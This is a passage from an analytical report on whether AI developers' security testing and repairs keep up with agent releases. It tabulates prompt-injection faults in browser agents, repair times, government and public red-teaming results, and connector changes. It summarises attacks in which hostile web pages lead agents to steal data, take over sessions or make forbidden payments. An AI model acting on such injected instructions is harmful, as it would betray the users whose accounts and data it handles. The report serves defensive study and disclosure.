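Others found much the same weakness. In January, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft in several products and recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. It did not name the products because their makers had declined to coordinate on disclosure. In August, the security company Zenity showed an attack on five browser agents, including Atlas and Claude's extension, that only required the user to visit a page. Callahan reports that some of the companies declined to fix it.

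Constantin counted four separate attacks on AI agents in about ten days of July 2026. One was the forged click that Manifold Security had found in Claude's extension. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version then available, checked all 90 of its code files, and confirmed that the fault was still there. The attack worked whether the user had chosen Opus, Sonnet or Fable because the fault was in the extension, so even a thorough test of the model would not have found it.

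### How long repairs take

The table brings together the published cases in which the date of the report is known.

| Fault and who found it | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent: takeover of a session (US government testers) | July 2025 | Fixed in one business day |
| Comet: puzzle page (LayerX) | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action; no fix reported 247 days later |
| Atlas: puzzle page (LayerX) | 30 October 2025 | Fixed; date not published |
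| Claude's extension: commands from any website (Koi) | December 2025 | Extension fixed in 20 days |
| Claude's extension: puzzle page (LayerX) | 26 January 2026 | Fix failed; no working fix reported 149 days later |
| Claude's extension: orders from other extensions (LayerX) | 27 April 2026 | Partial fix in nine days |
| Claude's extension: forged click (Manifold) | 21 May 2026 | Still open 54 days later |

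The difficulty of the repair does not explain all the variation. To fix the forged click, Manifold's researchers proposed one line of code that would reject any click made by a program. Anthropic replied that the wider problem remained open "pending a complete fix". A complete fix may well take longer, but Anthropic could have shipped that line in the meantime.

Breached.company, a small security blog, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 13 January 2026 and that two days later PromptArmor demonstrated the theft of a user's files through a weakness known since October. VentureBeat confirms that the demonstration came within days of the launch and worked on both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. If the October date is right, better testing would not have helped, because somebody had already found the weakness and the launch went ahead.

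### Government testing of ChatGPT agent

The best published example of successful testing led to a one-day repair. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how it was built, then attacked the released version. It found two ordinary software faults that OpenAI's other protections seemed to make harmless. CAISI could combine them with a prompt injection to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time.

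This collaboration was fast and useful, but the agent was apparently already public when CAISI found the faults. The collaboration also depended on a team that knew both conventional hacking and AI and could contact the company directly. Manifold's researchers had to use the ordinary reporting channel, where Anthropic closed both of their reports.

The UK institute started earlier, in May 2025. It tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in repeated rounds, with access that no real attacker would have, including a version of the model without some of its protections and the private reasoning of the program that monitors conversations. It made more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which revealed configuration errors in the product that let harmful inputs or outputs bypass every filter. OpenAI repaired the filters and settings between rounds, and had patched all seven universal jailbreaks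 in ChatGPT agent by launch. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a new universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* objects that once a company has fixed the faults its testers found, nobody knows how hard it is to find the next one. It also doubts that bans would stop an attacker with several accounts. The institute's account of how much effort a new attack took in its last rounds of testing partly answers the first objection. At launch, though, OpenAI had not yet given the institute the updated system to retest.

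A developer could roughly estimate how many faults remain by having two teams test the same feature separately. Suppose one team finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If its 8 faults are also 40% of all the faults, the total is about 20. The two teams together have found 14, so about 6 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It tends to underestimate the total for software, because both teams find the easy faults first, but even a low estimate is more informative than a list of repairs.

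### The public competition of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan worked with the UK institute to run what was then the largest public test of AI agents. Nearly 2,000 people took part, by The Decoder's count. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes and paid $171,800 in prizes. Every agent failed at least once, in some cases by disclosing another patient's medical record or making a forbidden payment.

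These results suggest that agents deployed in 2025 could not be relied on to withstand a determined attacker. But only about 3.4% of attacks succeeded, and if participants had spread them evenly, each agent would have faced about 1,900 attacks in each scenario. At that volume, each agent was almost certain to fail at least once. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that in a second competition a year later, 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and again no model resisted them all.

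The competition is weaker evidence about pace, because it tested the agents at one moment and did not compare a product before and after a new feature. The organisers later turned the attacks into a benchmark, ART, which is more useful for judging pace. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks from ART succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all the agents tested. In February 2026, attackers with 100 attempts beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark about 15% to 22% of the time. Corrections to the grading and a narrower definition of an attack explain part of the fall, but hardly all of it.

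Anthropic and OpenAI have both since reported results on Gray Swan's newer attack sets, where attack success rates also fell between generations. On one set, the rate fell by about two-thirds from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Because outsiders collected the attacks, these results are better evidence of progress than a developer's own changing tests. They show that models now resist known attacks much better, but a stronger attacker can undo much of that gain, as Opus 5's coding results showed. Progress is also not guaranteed, since ChatGPT agent was worse at resisting data theft than its predecessor, Operator.

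### Approved connectors that change

A product's safety tests can also go out of date when one of its parts changes. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors that were already available in the two products. Of these, 931 (37%) changed in a way that mattered to security, usually without notice to the companies that had approved them.

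Many of these changes were small, such as a reworded description. Others would have altered the result of a security review. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32 and gained the ability to edit and delete messages. Dropbox's went from 8 tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. Altogether, 21 connectors that had only been able to read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it, a rate of one every two days.

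PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it benefits from striking figures like "every 9 minutes". The read-only connectors that gained new powers make up less than 1% of the total, which makes the problem look more manageable. A company could review 21 connectors in six weeks if it knew which ones had changed. Reviewing the tools themselves would be much harder, since the number available in ChatGPT grew from about 7,100 to 20,200 in the same period.

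PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to use another AI service to answer requests. Anthropic's tests of Claude don't measure how those services handle hostile content.

### What developers publish about each surface

If a developer tests every surface but publishes only one overall score, its customers can't judge the feature they plan to use. The table compares the documents for three models, as VentureBeat described them in early 2026, with two cards from September.

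| Model | Injection results by surface | Results for repeated attempts | Results with and without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, browser, tool use, computer use | Yes, up to 200 attempts | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Benchmark scores only | No | No |
| Gemini 3 | Improvement over earlier models only | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use, computer use | Yes, up to 15 attempts | Only for confirmation rules |
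| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, browser, computer use, and a shared benchmark | Yes, up to 200 attempts | Yes |

OpenAI closed much of the gap with Anthropic in less than a year, but its results still tend to describe the model more than the product. According to its GPT-5.5 Instant card, for example, OpenAI ran its evaluations without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. Testing this way makes models easier to compare but does not measure how well the whole product protects users.

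Google has published much less. It called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and named four outside organisations that had tested it, but gave no attack success rate. The most informative recent figure for a Google model, from Gray Swan's benchmark, appeared in Anthropic's system card. VentureBeat's comparison leaves out Meta and xAI, so it does not show whether Google or Anthropic is closer to normal industry practice.

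Publishing more detail also makes a company look worse. The 78.6% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.6 is known only because Anthropic allowed 200 attempts and published the result. The testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over several turns, and OpenAI's card had no equivalent measure of this increase. A customer who chose the developer with the lowest published rate would therefore reward the one that had tested least.

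### Allowing for the biases

Almost everyone who produced this evidence had an incentive to reach the conclusions they did. Researchers publish attacks that succeed and rarely mention those that fail, which makes products look less safe than they are. Security companies have the same incentive, and they also have products to sell. CIO Influence's *LayerX Security Unveils The First Dedicated Security Solution for Agentic AI Browsers*, for example, announces LayerX's product for protecting AI browsers. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the University of Washington study, in which Microsoft's browser did comparatively well, though the study also reported the browser's weakness with tabs.

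Developers' results tend to favor their own products, because developers choose the tests and can drop one that is no longer useful or flattering. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic stopped reporting attacks by users in its prompt injection results. Anthropic had a sound reason, but the change made its results harder to compare from year to year.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no developer publishes how many features it delayed, restricted or abandoned because of a test. Suppose a company tests 50 features, holds back ten and releases 40, four of which later prove to have serious faults. The public sees four failures in 40 launches but doesn't see the ten features that testing stopped. Individual cases become known, such as the newer Astra model that OpenAI held back in September 2026, but a few cases can't show how often testing holds back a release.

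Because of these biases, nobody can calculate what share of features companies release without enough testing or tell whether that share is growing. The evidence about testing time is too limited to help, since it rests mainly on one newspaper's sources and a model released in 2025.

Even if publication is selective, a fault that others can reproduce is real. Claude's extension accepted forged clicks on 7 July 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic learned of the problem, and a news outlet with no security product to sell confirmed this in the code. OpenAI itself reported that CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent worked. Several teams with different funding independently found that browser agents weaken the separation between websites. Nearly all of them worked in test accounts, so although they showed that customers were using products with serious faults, they did not show that customers had lost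 data.

The biases also do little to weaken the evidence from falling rates on shared benchmarks, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose those attacks. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that developers' tests of how models respond to known attacks have broadly kept up with releases, but that for browser agents, their repairs and their tests of the complete product have not. Most of the faults outsiders found were in the extension, the access the browser gave the agent, or the way two parts worked together, and a better model offers limited protection against such faults. There is too little independent testing of memory or voice in finished products to say whether the same is true of them.

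Developers could make the next assessment much easier by publishing, for each feature, the number of serious faults they found before launch, the number anyone found in the 90 days after launch, and the median time to repair them. They already need these figures to run a staged release properly.
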